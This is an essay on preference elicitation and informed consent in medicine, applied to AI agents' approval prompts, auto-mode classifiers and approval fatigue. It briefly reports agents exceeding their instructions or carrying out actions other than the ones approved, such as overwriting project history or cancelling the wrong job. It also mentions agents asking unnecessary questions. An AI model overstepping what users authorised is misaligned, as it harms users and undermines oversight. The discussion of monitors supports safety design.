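*A randomized trial among women with heavy menstruation* (Vuorma, Teperi and colleagues, 2004) reports a Finnish trial of a booklet without an interview, involving 363 women at 14 hospitals. Some of the women received the booklet by post before their first appointment. A year later, they had taken more courses of medication than the other women, and fewer had left their treatment undecided. Health, satisfaction and costs did not differ markedly. *Interventions to improve access to care for abnormal uterine bleeding*, a review of such studies, mentions a booklet that made no difference to women's knowledge, apparently this one. If the booklet taught them little, the trial is a weak test of informing women without asking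 what matters to them.

### Open questions, ratings and rankings

The simplest way to find out what someone values is to ask an open question, such as "What matters most to you about this?" People can then raise things the questioner never considered, such as a fear of anaesthetics or a sister's wedding in June. This approach depends on people being able to name their priorities without prompting. Kennedy and colleagues noticed that many women were clearer about which treatment they did not want than about which they did, so their questionnaires asked about both.

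Ratings are easier to compare. The person scores each consideration, perhaps from 0 to 10, but they can give everything a 10. The women in the chemotherapy survey by Lee and colleagues nearly did this with their main goals.

Ranking, as with the nurse's cards, forces people to choose, but it doesn't show how much more they care about one thing than another. A woman who ranks a short hospital stay above avoiding a scar may care almost equally about both, or hardly at all about the scar.

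Both methods also tend to leave out amounts. A traveller can't sensibly answer "Is price more important than comfort?" without knowing how much extra they would pay and how much comfort they would gain. Almost anyone would pay £1 more for a bed on a night train, but few would pay £1,000. A trade-off exercise includes the amounts in the question, as in "Would you take four weeks off work to have your periods stop for good?" The questioner then varies the number of weeks until the answer changes.

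### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

Health economists use two formal trade-off exercises to place a state of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Suppose a man has angina and expects to live another 20 years with it.

In the standard gamble, he imagines a treatment that has probability p of giving him 20 years in full health and otherwise kills him at once. The interviewer changes p until he can't choose between taking the treatment and keeping the angina. If that happens at p = 0.95, the value u of life with angina is

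u = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

In the time trade-off, nothing is left to chance. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good to him as 20 years with angina. If he says 17, then

20 × u = 17 × 1, so u = 0.85

The man has given two different values for the same illness. This is common, since the gamble usually produces higher values than the time trade-off. The gamble assumes that people give a 5 per cent risk of death exactly 5 per cent weight, but many give a small chance of disaster more weight than that, especially when they could avoid it altogether. The man may refuse the gamble because he dreads the risk, even if the angina bothers him a good deal.

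The time trade-off assumes that every year is worth the same to him. If he cares less about distant years, giving up the last three costs him less than it seems. Suppose each year is worth 5 per cent less to him than the one before. Then

u = (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁷) / (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.90

Other people refuse to give up any time, perhaps because they want to see a grandchild grow up. The method then gives their illness a value of 1, the same value as perfect health.

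These differences can change a decision. A hypothetical operation that cures 92 per cent of patients and kills the other 8 per cent would have a value of 0.92 on the same scale.

| Method | Value of life with angina | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.95 | Keep the angina |
| Time trade-off | 0.85 | Have the operation |
| Time trade-off, adjusted for caring less about later years | 0.90 | Have the operation, narrowly |

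A doctor who used only one of these methods would not know that another would give the opposite answer. The exercises are better suited to comparing treatments across many patients. For their cost analysis, Kennedy and colleagues asked the women about mobility, pain and other aspects of health, then converted the answers into values that earlier researchers had obtained from time trade-off interviews with 3,395 members of the British public. Such values can help a health service decide what to fund, but they are averages from other people and may not match an individual patient's preferences.

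### Learning weights from choices

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways. Researchers never ask them directly how important anything is, but use a statistical model to estimate the weights that best explain their choices. The synthetic cancer patients in the study by Cheng and colleagues answered questions of this type.

Suppose a traveller's choices between journeys fit this formula for the value V of a journey:

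V = −0.02 × price in pounds − 0.6 × hours of travel

An hour is then worth 0.6 / 0.02 = £30 to the traveller. In the usual model, the probability of choosing journey A over journey B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A costs £60 more but is three hours shorter, V_A − V_B = −1.2 + 1.8 = 0.6, and we would expect the traveller to choose A about 65 per cent of the time.

Choosing between two journeys is more natural than imagining a gamble with one's life, and the answers show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. But the model can only find weights for features that the researcher listed. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the weights add up, so a low enough price can make up for anything. That assumption is wrong for a traveller who won't fly at night under any circumstances. Estimating one person's weights also takes many answers. The small neural network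 that learned individuals' views on donor kidneys, for example, used 20 decisions from each person. Researchers therefore often pool the answers and report the weights of a group.

People can even rank two options one way when asked to choose between them and the opposite way when asked to value each one. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who answers this inconsistently may not have a settled preference yet, and an agent that asked only one of the questions would miss the inconsistency.

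### Exercises that help people decide

The methods described so far mainly help a questioner measure what someone values. Decision aids often include exercises, called values clarification methods, that are meant to help the person work this out. In *Clarifying values* (2013), Angela Fagerlin and colleagues define them as ways to help patients think about how desirable the options or their features are, so they can identify which option they prefer. They found no single best design, and developers rarely cited a theory to justify theirs.

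Holly Witteman and colleagues later combined the results of 43 trials in *Clarifying Values* (2021). They left out studies that had tested an exercise only as part of a whole decision aid, so their results reflect the effect of the asking rather than the information around it. People who did an explicit exercise were about 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their values. They also had slightly less decisional conflict, meaning they felt less unsure about the choice.

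The exercises that did best at preventing mismatched choices used multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate how much each consideration matters and a formula uses those ratings to score the options. The test tends to favor this method, because researchers check people's choices against the same kind of ratings that the formula uses. Even so, the average benefit is small, at four fewer mismatches in every 100 decisions. That may justify a short exercise before surgery, but not before every purchase an agent makes.

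### Questions that come too late or too early

Doctors usually ask about preferences in conversation, where the effect of a question depends on what came before it. *When neurologists solicit patients’ treatment preferences* (Toerien, 2023) analysed recordings of 223 consultations at two British centres. The research team identified 623 points at which someone had to decide on a treatment, test or referral, and 149 requests for the patient's view. Many of these requests came after the neurologist had made a recommendation or just before one.

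A neurologist described two possibilities to a patient with possible multiple sclerosis: a short course of steroids or a referral to a specialist. Before asking which she preferred, he recommended the steroids because she had mentioned difficulty with stairs. She replied that the stairs only made her tingle more and that she was usually carrying heavy bags. He acknowledged that they could leave it alone, again recommended "a wee trial" of steroids, and asked, "How d'you feel about that". After a silence she said "Yeah", and a moment later added "I think", which he took as agreement.

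This neurologist asked his open question when he already knew that she was reluctant and had just argued for the treatment twice. He was in effect asking her to drop her objection, and to refuse she would have had to contradict a specialist. A researcher using a checklist would still give him credit for listing the options and asking an open question.

Wording can put similar pressure on people. Toerien cites a study of a Norwegian hospital where doctors introduced an alternative to their recommendation with phrases such as "If you are very impatient". To choose the alternative, a patient had to accept an unflattering description of themselves.

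Asking before any recommendation avoids this pressure but can leave the patient with nothing to base an answer on. One young woman had come to find out whether her headaches were serious. The neurologist thought they were migraines and asked, "D'you want this treated", without having mentioned any treatment. She said she knew how to deal with migraines, and he left the decision to her. She was free to refuse treatment, but it isn't clear that she knew what the options were. Another patient, asked if the symptoms were bad enough for tablets, sensibly asked what kind.

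Toerien recommends that doctors tell patients there is a decision to make, list the options with their advantages and drawbacks, and only then ask what the patient thinks. A few neurologists in the recordings did this without being trained to. Toerien explains how a badly timed question can undermine a choice, but doesn't measure whether patients who heard a full list got treatments that suited them better. Toerien also doesn't blame the neurologist who pressed for steroids, since doctors have a duty to make sure patients understand what a treatment could do for them.

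An agent that writes "I've found the perfect hotel. Shall I book it?" asks for the user's view only after making a recommendation. The user hasn't seen the other hotels the agent considered, so the recommendation is hard to question, even though people may find it easier to disagree with software than with a medical consultant. "Do you want travel insurance?" gives too little guidance if the user doesn't know what the insurance covers.

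### Language models as interviewers

A language model can adapt each question to the previous answer, unlike a nurse following a fixed script. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about topics such as which articles they liked to read and when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the version, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for them to judge.

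The model then predicted the same people's judgments on new cases, often better than it did from instructions they had written or examples they had labelled. Users also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. That is useful if the aim is to help people form a preference, but it also means the questions may have influenced their answers.

More recent work has trained models to ask better questions. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for replies that improved the rest of a simulated conversation, not just for good immediate answers. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI system's help, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model and the task took 10.4 per cent less time. Good questions can evidently save people time, but a satisfied writer may not have received the document that best matched their priorities.

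Anthropic reported in December 2025 that an AI interviewer had talked to 1,250 professionals about their work for 10 to 15 minutes each, and that about 97 per cent felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But people can feel understood by an interviewer that would predict their choices badly. The GATE researchers used a harder test, in which their model had to predict answers it had not yet seen.

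People do not always welcome questions about their values. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) studied AI systems that help people with health goals, such as exercising more, and ask for their reasons when they don't follow the plan. In focus groups, probing for deeper values often made people feel judged or guilty, and some found explicit talk of values annoying or passive-aggressive. The timing probably made this worse, because asking why someone skipped the gym sounds like a reproach. In the British trial, where nurses asked about priorities before any decision, 96 per cent of the women who returned a questionnaire found the interview easy to take part in.

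Chen compared ways of asking in a large experiment. Open questions made people feel they had given a more complete account, but took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier but risked narrower answers. The nurse's cards were a compromise, since the set about the appointment ended by asking whether the woman wanted anything else. An AI interviewer could also suggest a few likely priorities and leave room for others, though, as the COPREF shoppers showed, it may first have to explain some of its suggestions.

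### Outcomes before options

Both the British interview and Toerien's recordings suggest that an agent should ask about outcomes before it asks for a choice. The nurse left the question about treatment until near the end, but by then the women had had six weeks to read about the options. An agent would have to supply that background in a sentence or two, and could start by telling a traveller that the fares differ in price and in what happens if plans change.

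It could then ask, "How much extra would you pay to be able to cancel?" Suppose the traveller says up to £50, and the flexible ticket costs £40 more. The agent can choose the flexible ticket, and if the difference rises to £60 while it is booking, it can switch to the cheaper one without asking again. If it had asked "Cheap or flexible?" and the traveller had said "flexible", it would have to ask again when the price changed. An answer about an outcome also makes misunderstandings easier to spot. A traveller who would pay £50 to be able to cancel but asks for the non-refundable fare has probably misread the conditions.

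The agent should also check that it has understood. The summary form let women see what the nurse had written before a doctor acted on it, although Kennedy and colleagues did not test that step separately. Reading an answer back is a weak check, because people tend to say yes to a summary that sounds about right, much as the patient with the heavy bags said yes to steroids. The agent could instead test its understanding on a new case, as the GATE researchers did: "If the flexible ticket cost £70 more, would you rather have the cheap one?" If the traveller says no, the agent has misunderstood something and should find out what before it buys a ticket.

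## Getting informed consent to a specific action

A traveller who says they would pay up to £50 extra for a ticket they can cancel has told the agent what kind of ticket to look for, but hasn't agreed to buy one. The agent elicits preferences like this before anyone has proposed an action. Consent is a yes to one proposed action, such as buying a particular seat for £212, and the agent needs it before charging the card.

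A person can consent to an action without stating their priorities, or state their priorities without consenting to anything. Susan gave only her consent, while the women who ranked cards with a nurse had stated their priorities but hadn't yet agreed to any treatment. An agent also can't infer much about someone's values from their consent. The traveller may accept the £212 seat because it is ideal, because the agent offered no other, or because they are tired of answering questions.

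### The elements of informed consent

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements. The last column of the table applies them to AI agents by analogy and is not a legal standard for software.

| Element | In a hospital | When an agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The doctor explains the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives | The agent states what it will do, what could go wrong and what it could do instead |
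| Understanding | The patient grasps the explanation | The user knows what will be different afterwards |
| Voluntariness | Nobody pressures or manipulates the patient | The user can refuse without a penalty, such as losing the work done so far |
| Capacity | The patient is able to weigh the information and decide | The user is fit to decide |
| Authorisation | The patient agrees to this procedure | The user agrees to this action, and the agent carries it out unchanged |

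Each element can fail on its own. Anna Mohr authorised an operation on one ear, and her surgeon operated on the other. AI agents can also carry out a different action from the one their user approved, according to research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

### Which risks a doctor must mention

The leading British case on disclosure is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in a vaginal birth they face a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too broad to follow the head through the birth canal. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan's policy was not to mention it to diabetic women because most would then ask for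 a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and the complications left him with serious disabilities.

The lower courts mainly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have said as little as McLellan did. They also focused on the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was small. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would.

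Whether a risk is material depends on more than its probability. The court took the second part of its test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which an operation carried a small risk of blinding a patient who could see with only one eye. She had asked anxiously about risks, and even a small chance of losing her remaining sight mattered a great deal to her.

Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that nobody can consider a procedure in isolation from its alternatives, because most medical decisions aren't simple yes-or-no questions. This makes consent more like elicitation, since a patient can't properly consent to one treatment without hearing about the others and thinking about which she prefers. A prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" gives the user no alternatives to compare.

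The judgment concerns doctors and bodily injury. If developers applied its test to agents, the second part could require more of an agent than of most doctors, because the agent may have read years of the user's messages. For example, an agent that has seen that a traveller's father is in hospital should know that a no-refund rule matters to this traveller, even on a cheap fare where most people would ignore it.

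### Acting without the conversation

The law excuses doctors from this conversation in a few situations. In an emergency, they may treat a patient who is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. If a patient lacks capacity but there is time, someone else, often a surrogate, has to decide. A patient can also waive the explanation by making clear that they would rather not discuss the risks. A doctor may also withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but the court warned doctors not to use this "therapeutic exception" to stop patients from making choices the doctor considers unwise.

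Real emergencies are probably rare for most agents. If an agent sees a thief emptying its user's bank account at night and can't wake the user, it might reasonably freeze the card, which the user can unfreeze later. But a user in a meeting, unlike an unconscious patient, can decide after the meeting, and most purchases can wait an hour.

Waivers will be much more common. A user who says "just book it, I don't want the details" has excused the agent from explaining the fare rules, but hasn't agreed to an upgrade. Permission rules set in advance are a broader form of waiver and raise other difficulties. The therapeutic exception should almost never apply to agents. An agent that hides a drawback because the user would otherwise choose something else is following McLellan's policy.

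### What a signature shows

A signed form records authorisation, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient understood. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "routinely demanding [the patient's] signature on a consent form".

In *Patients' and Cardiologists' Perceptions of the Benefits of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, Rothberg, Sivalingam and colleagues (2010) surveyed 153 patients at one American hospital who had consented to elective catheterisation, an examination of the heart's arteries, and to stenting if it seemed appropriate. In stable heart disease, stenting only relieves chest pain, but 88 per cent of the patients expected it to reduce their risk of a heart attack. Almost three-quarters thought they would probably have a heart attack within five years without stenting. NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010) reports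 that 82 per cent expected stenting to protect them from a fatal heart attack.

The 88 per cent figure describes patients who had agreed to stenting, but only 53 of the 153 went on to have the procedure. The study was also small. Rothberg and colleagues had little information about what doctors had told the patients beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether a patient had forgotten the explanation or never heard it.

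Recordings suggest that many patients never hear about the limits of stenting. Consultant360's *Cardiologists overstate benefits of coronary intervention for stable angina* describes a study by Sarah Goff and her team of conversations between 20 cardiologists and 40 patients with stable angina. Cardiologists said in only two conversations that stenting could ease angina but would not reduce the risk of a heart attack or death. They explicitly overstated the benefits in five.

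Most cardiologists in Rothberg's survey knew the evidence, and 63 per cent said that the benefits in hypothetical cases were limited to relieving symptoms. But of those who saw no benefit in two of the cases, 43 per cent would have gone ahead anyway. A doctor who would go ahead without expecting any benefit may have little to gain from checking whether the patient has understood.

Larger studies have found the same misunderstanding. *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* cites interviews with 1,650 patients, 83 per cent of whom expected to live longer as well as feel better, although their cardiologists did not expect them to live longer. *Regional variation in coronary angiography rates* cites interviews with 991 patients at ten American hospitals, who also understood the benefits poorly. Their understanding varied significantly between hospitals, which suggests that the quality of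 the explanation matters, not just wishful thinking.

### Trials of better explanations

Patients learn more when someone makes an effort to inform them. *Interventions to promote informed consent*, a 2013 Cochrane review, covers 65 randomised trials, mostly of written materials, videos and decision aids, with 9,021 patients in total. When tested within a day, patients given extra help scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge than those who went through the usual process. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with help knew more than about 70 per cent of those without it. Consultations took 1.66 minutes longer on average, and patients were no more anxious. But only one trial tried to measure informed consent as a whole, including whether patients weighed the information, and its design was weak.

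Asking patients to repeat key information back before they sign a consent form can improve their understanding and still leave them knowing too little. In a 2010 trial by Fink and colleagues with 575 American surgical patients, doctors asked one group to do this. Those patients answered 71.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent under the usual process.

Going over people's mistakes with them may work better. Kesänen and colleagues (2016) ran a Finnish trial with 100 patients awaiting spinal surgery. Some of them took a knowledge test, got it back corrected and discussed it with a nurse by phone. On admission to hospital, this group scored 21.6 out of 27, compared with 15.4 for the others, though having already taken a test may have helped. The method is less reliable for people deciding whether to join a research study. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed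 54 interventions in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*. Half of the extended discussions improved understanding significantly, but only a third of the tests with feedback did.

Software can take over some of the explaining. *Enhancing Informed Consent* (Jamal, Samnani and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that people knew more after consent by video or computer than after conventional methods, although the results varied widely between studies. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 lowered the reading level of 15 American medical centres' consent forms from about 14 years of schooling to about 9. But simpler text may lose content. When a model shortened the sentences in a Korean document on liver surgery, reviewers rated the document's descriptions of risk lower than before.

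Letting patients ask questions may help more than simplifying the form. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial in which some patients could ask a GPT-3 model questions about coronary angiography. These patients understood the risks better than patients who went through the usual process with a doctor, and were about equally satisfied.

### Approving a dangerous command

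An AI agent's closest equivalent to a consent form is the approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one specific action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of these prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

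Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier model decides in place of the user whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, while it blocked 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

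Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many routine prompts stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Some of the decline could also occur because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on.

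The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so the command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Developers may be more careful with their own projects. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more attentive or more eager to finish.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, which it made the default for many users that month. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. To support the change, it cites real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

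### What the prompt tells the user

Even an attentive reader can't tell from some prompts what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script does.

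Hossain and colleagues tested more informative prompts with 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later fills a file called report.csv with raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only the request has no reason to object.

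| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

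The last version stated in words that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. In this sample, people approved fewer unsafe requests with it than with the log, but after adjustment the effect could range from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The evidence for giving people more information is stronger than the evidence for this particular layout. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four unsafe requests, and they saw only 12 requests each, which gave them little time to tire.

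People without a software background can also catch many unwanted actions when the prompt is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 such people approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day. They refused 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, far above the 13.6 per cent among Anthropic's testers. But seven of Yan's 18 actions were of this kind, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole session, so Yan's participants had more reason to keep looking for problems.

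Not every approval in that study was a mistake. Twelve of the 34 accepted $12 travel insurance that the task didn't call for, and some of them may have wanted it. Yan therefore distinguishes between whether the task authorised an action and whether the person wanted it.

### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, and infers that they scrutinise plans more. They probably do, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language, arrives while it is still easy to change course, and comes up less often than a permission prompt. A plan also shows users choices they would otherwise not see. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners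 understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and are less clear about the agents' decisions.

But users could reject more plans without reading them any more closely. A plan contains many choices, and the user may send it back because of any one of them. Suppose that a user objects to each choice with a probability of 0.03, the same as for a single command, and that the objections are independent. The probability of rejecting a plan with 16 choices is then

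1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

which matches the observed rate.

A rejection may also mean something different in the two cases, since sending back a plan with a comment is an ordinary way to improve it, while refusing a command can stop the work. Agents may make more mistakes in plans because they write plans when they know least about what the user wants. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. Anthropic's two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. An experiment could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, then compare how many notice it.

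An objection to a plan is usually more informative than a refusal of a single action. If a user clicks "deny" when an agent asks to delete a folder, the agent can't tell whether they want to keep the folder, want a backup first or never wanted anything tidied up. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. Some platforms already let users do more than approve or deny. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that the user can change its details or add context.

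### Safe actions that nobody wanted

An automated check can block a command that would wipe a database, because almost nobody wants that. But it can't be used to work out whether a traveller would prefer the cheap ticket or the flexible one, because both purchases are safe. A similar check would have allowed Susan's operation, because her cancer was confirmed, the procedure was standard and she had agreed to it.

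An automated check on dangerous actions may be wrong about what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of such a check, a classifier, on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The classifier let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't said that it may overwrite the project's history.

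In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode should block this, but the agent still has to ask which job the user meant.

### A sample request

Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for an approval prompt. It should repeat the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its overall consequence and let the user check the evidence. *Montgomery* suggests adding the reasonable alternatives. Suppose that a user has told an agent, "Cancel my old phone contract." A prompt that read "Cancel contract for number ending 482? Allow / Deny" would be accurate. An automated check would probably let it through, since the user had asked for exactly that. A better request would be:

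> You asked me to "cancel my old phone contract", which costs £18 a month. If I cancel it, you will lose the number ending 482 on 31 January. The network may then give it to someone else, and I won't be able to get it back.
>
> I'm assuming you no longer need this number. That may be wrong, because your bank sent a security code to it in October (view message).
>
> I could:
>
> - cancel the contract and give up the number
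> - move the number to a pay-as-you-go SIM, which costs £10 once and ends the monthly charge
> - leave the contract as it is
>
> Which would you like? I won't change anything until you reply.

This takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is reasonable before giving up a phone number but far too long before renaming a file. Because there are three options, the user can't click "allow" out of habit. The agent should ask again if they reply "OK", but a reply like "Move it, I still need it for the bank" is good evidence that they understood.

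## The burden of questions, and instructions given in advance

The request about the phone contract takes about half a minute to read, so an agent that sent forty like it in a day would use up twenty minutes of its user's time. Questions also take effort to answer, some are distressing, and work may stop until the answer arrives. The ticket calculations set the total burden of asking at 1, but these different parts of it need different remedies.

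### Time, effort, distress and delay

Helping patients choose adds little to the length of a consultation. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 trials, pooled the trials that had timed the visit. Visits averaged 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used a decision aid with the patient in the room (eight trials, 2,702 patients). The reviewers found no difference when patients used the aid beforehand, but that result comes from five trials with only 420 patients and is compatible with anything from a visit almost eight minutes shorter to one about two minutes longer.

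These figures leave out the time patients spend elsewhere. Someone who watches a video at home the night before still spends time on it, and in the British trial on heavy bleeding, the nurse's interview before the appointment took 20 minutes. Similarly, an agent that sends its questions ahead so the user can answer them on the train moves the burden to a better time but doesn't remove it.

The time it takes to read a question is also a poor measure of the effort needed to answer it. A programmer might read "Should users be able to recover deleted accounts?" in two seconds but need an hour to answer. The agent can do some of that work by explaining what depends on the choice, but then the programmer has more to read.

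The best evidence on distress comes from surrogates. *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covers 40 studies of 2,854 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else, mostly at the end of life. In the studies that measured it, at least a third of them suffered emotionally from having to decide. They reported stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen rightly, often for months and sometimes for years. This distress could not always be separated from grief, and many of the studies took place long after the event. But *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of intensive care patients' families in which signs of post-traumatic stress were especially common among relatives who had taken part in end-of-life decisions.

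Few users of an AI agent will face anything so painful, but one of Wendler and Rid's findings may still apply. Surrogates often said it helped to know what the patient wanted. When an agent has to ask one person to decide for another, such as a daughter who manages her father's affairs, it can make the question easier by showing her anything he has said on the subject.

Delay matters more for agents than for doctors, because an agent may be working while its user is asleep. If it stops at 11 pm to ask a half-minute question and the user sees it at 7 am, the work is delayed by eight hours. The same question at 3 pm might have delayed it by one minute. An agent can lose less time by asking before the user leaves, or by carrying on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer.

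### How users and agents share the work

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between starting and stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent were to get a password or other access that the agent could not infer, and 11 per cent were to request approval.

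Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from checking each step to watching the work, and it argues against rules requiring people to approve every action.

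This interpretation is reasonable, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Manual approval was the default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly just because people found the setting. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have asked questions that were unnecessary or came at the wrong moments.

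Watching an agent works better in programming than it would in many other jobs, because a programmer can run the code and see it fail. Someone whose agent has chosen an insurance policy may never find out that another would have suited them better. Even in Anthropic's data, people were less involved where the agent had more to decide. Across its customers' agents, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

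### Users who want different amounts of checking

Users differ in how often they want to hear from an agent, from confirming every step to hearing nothing until the work is done. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recognise such preferences. It lists 14 ways in which users' preferences may vary, including how often the agent should ask for confirmation, how fast it should go and how it should handle errors. Each has two or three settings, for a total of 31. A language model plays a user with one of these settings and has to reveal it through behaviour. For example, a user who likes a fast pace might put the whole task into one short message.

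Other language models then rated the conversations from 1 to 5. Agents that took the user's preferences into account scored 7.6 per cent higher for user experience on average, with gains ranging from 3.6 per cent for Kimi K2 to 11.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Efficiency, which covers unnecessary steps and delays, remained the lowest of the seven ratings for all four models, and no model reached 3.5 on it.

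The ratings agreed only moderately to fairly well with those of human judges (correlations of 0.52 to 0.78). A simulated user also doesn't get tired or run short of time, so the test can't measure how many questions a real person will answer before giving up. The decline in attention among Anthropic's testers after 50 approval prompts is more relevant, but it doesn't establish a general limit either, because answering 50 questions about surgery is a different burden from answering 50 about file names.

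An agent could ask each user how often to check, remember the answer, and perhaps do the same for other preferences. A standing instruction is a preference or permission that someone records in advance, so that an agent can apply it to many later decisions without asking again. Medicine has tried this on a large scale.

### Planning for a time when nobody can ask

A living will is an advance directive in which people say which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In a durable power of attorney for health care, they instead name someone to decide for them. Both belong to advance care planning, the wider process of thinking about future care and discussing it with family and doctors. The American Medical Association, in *Advance Care Planning* (2022), calls this planning valuable for everyone, whatever their age or health. The US Patient Self-Determination Act requires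 hospitals to tell patients about advance directives.

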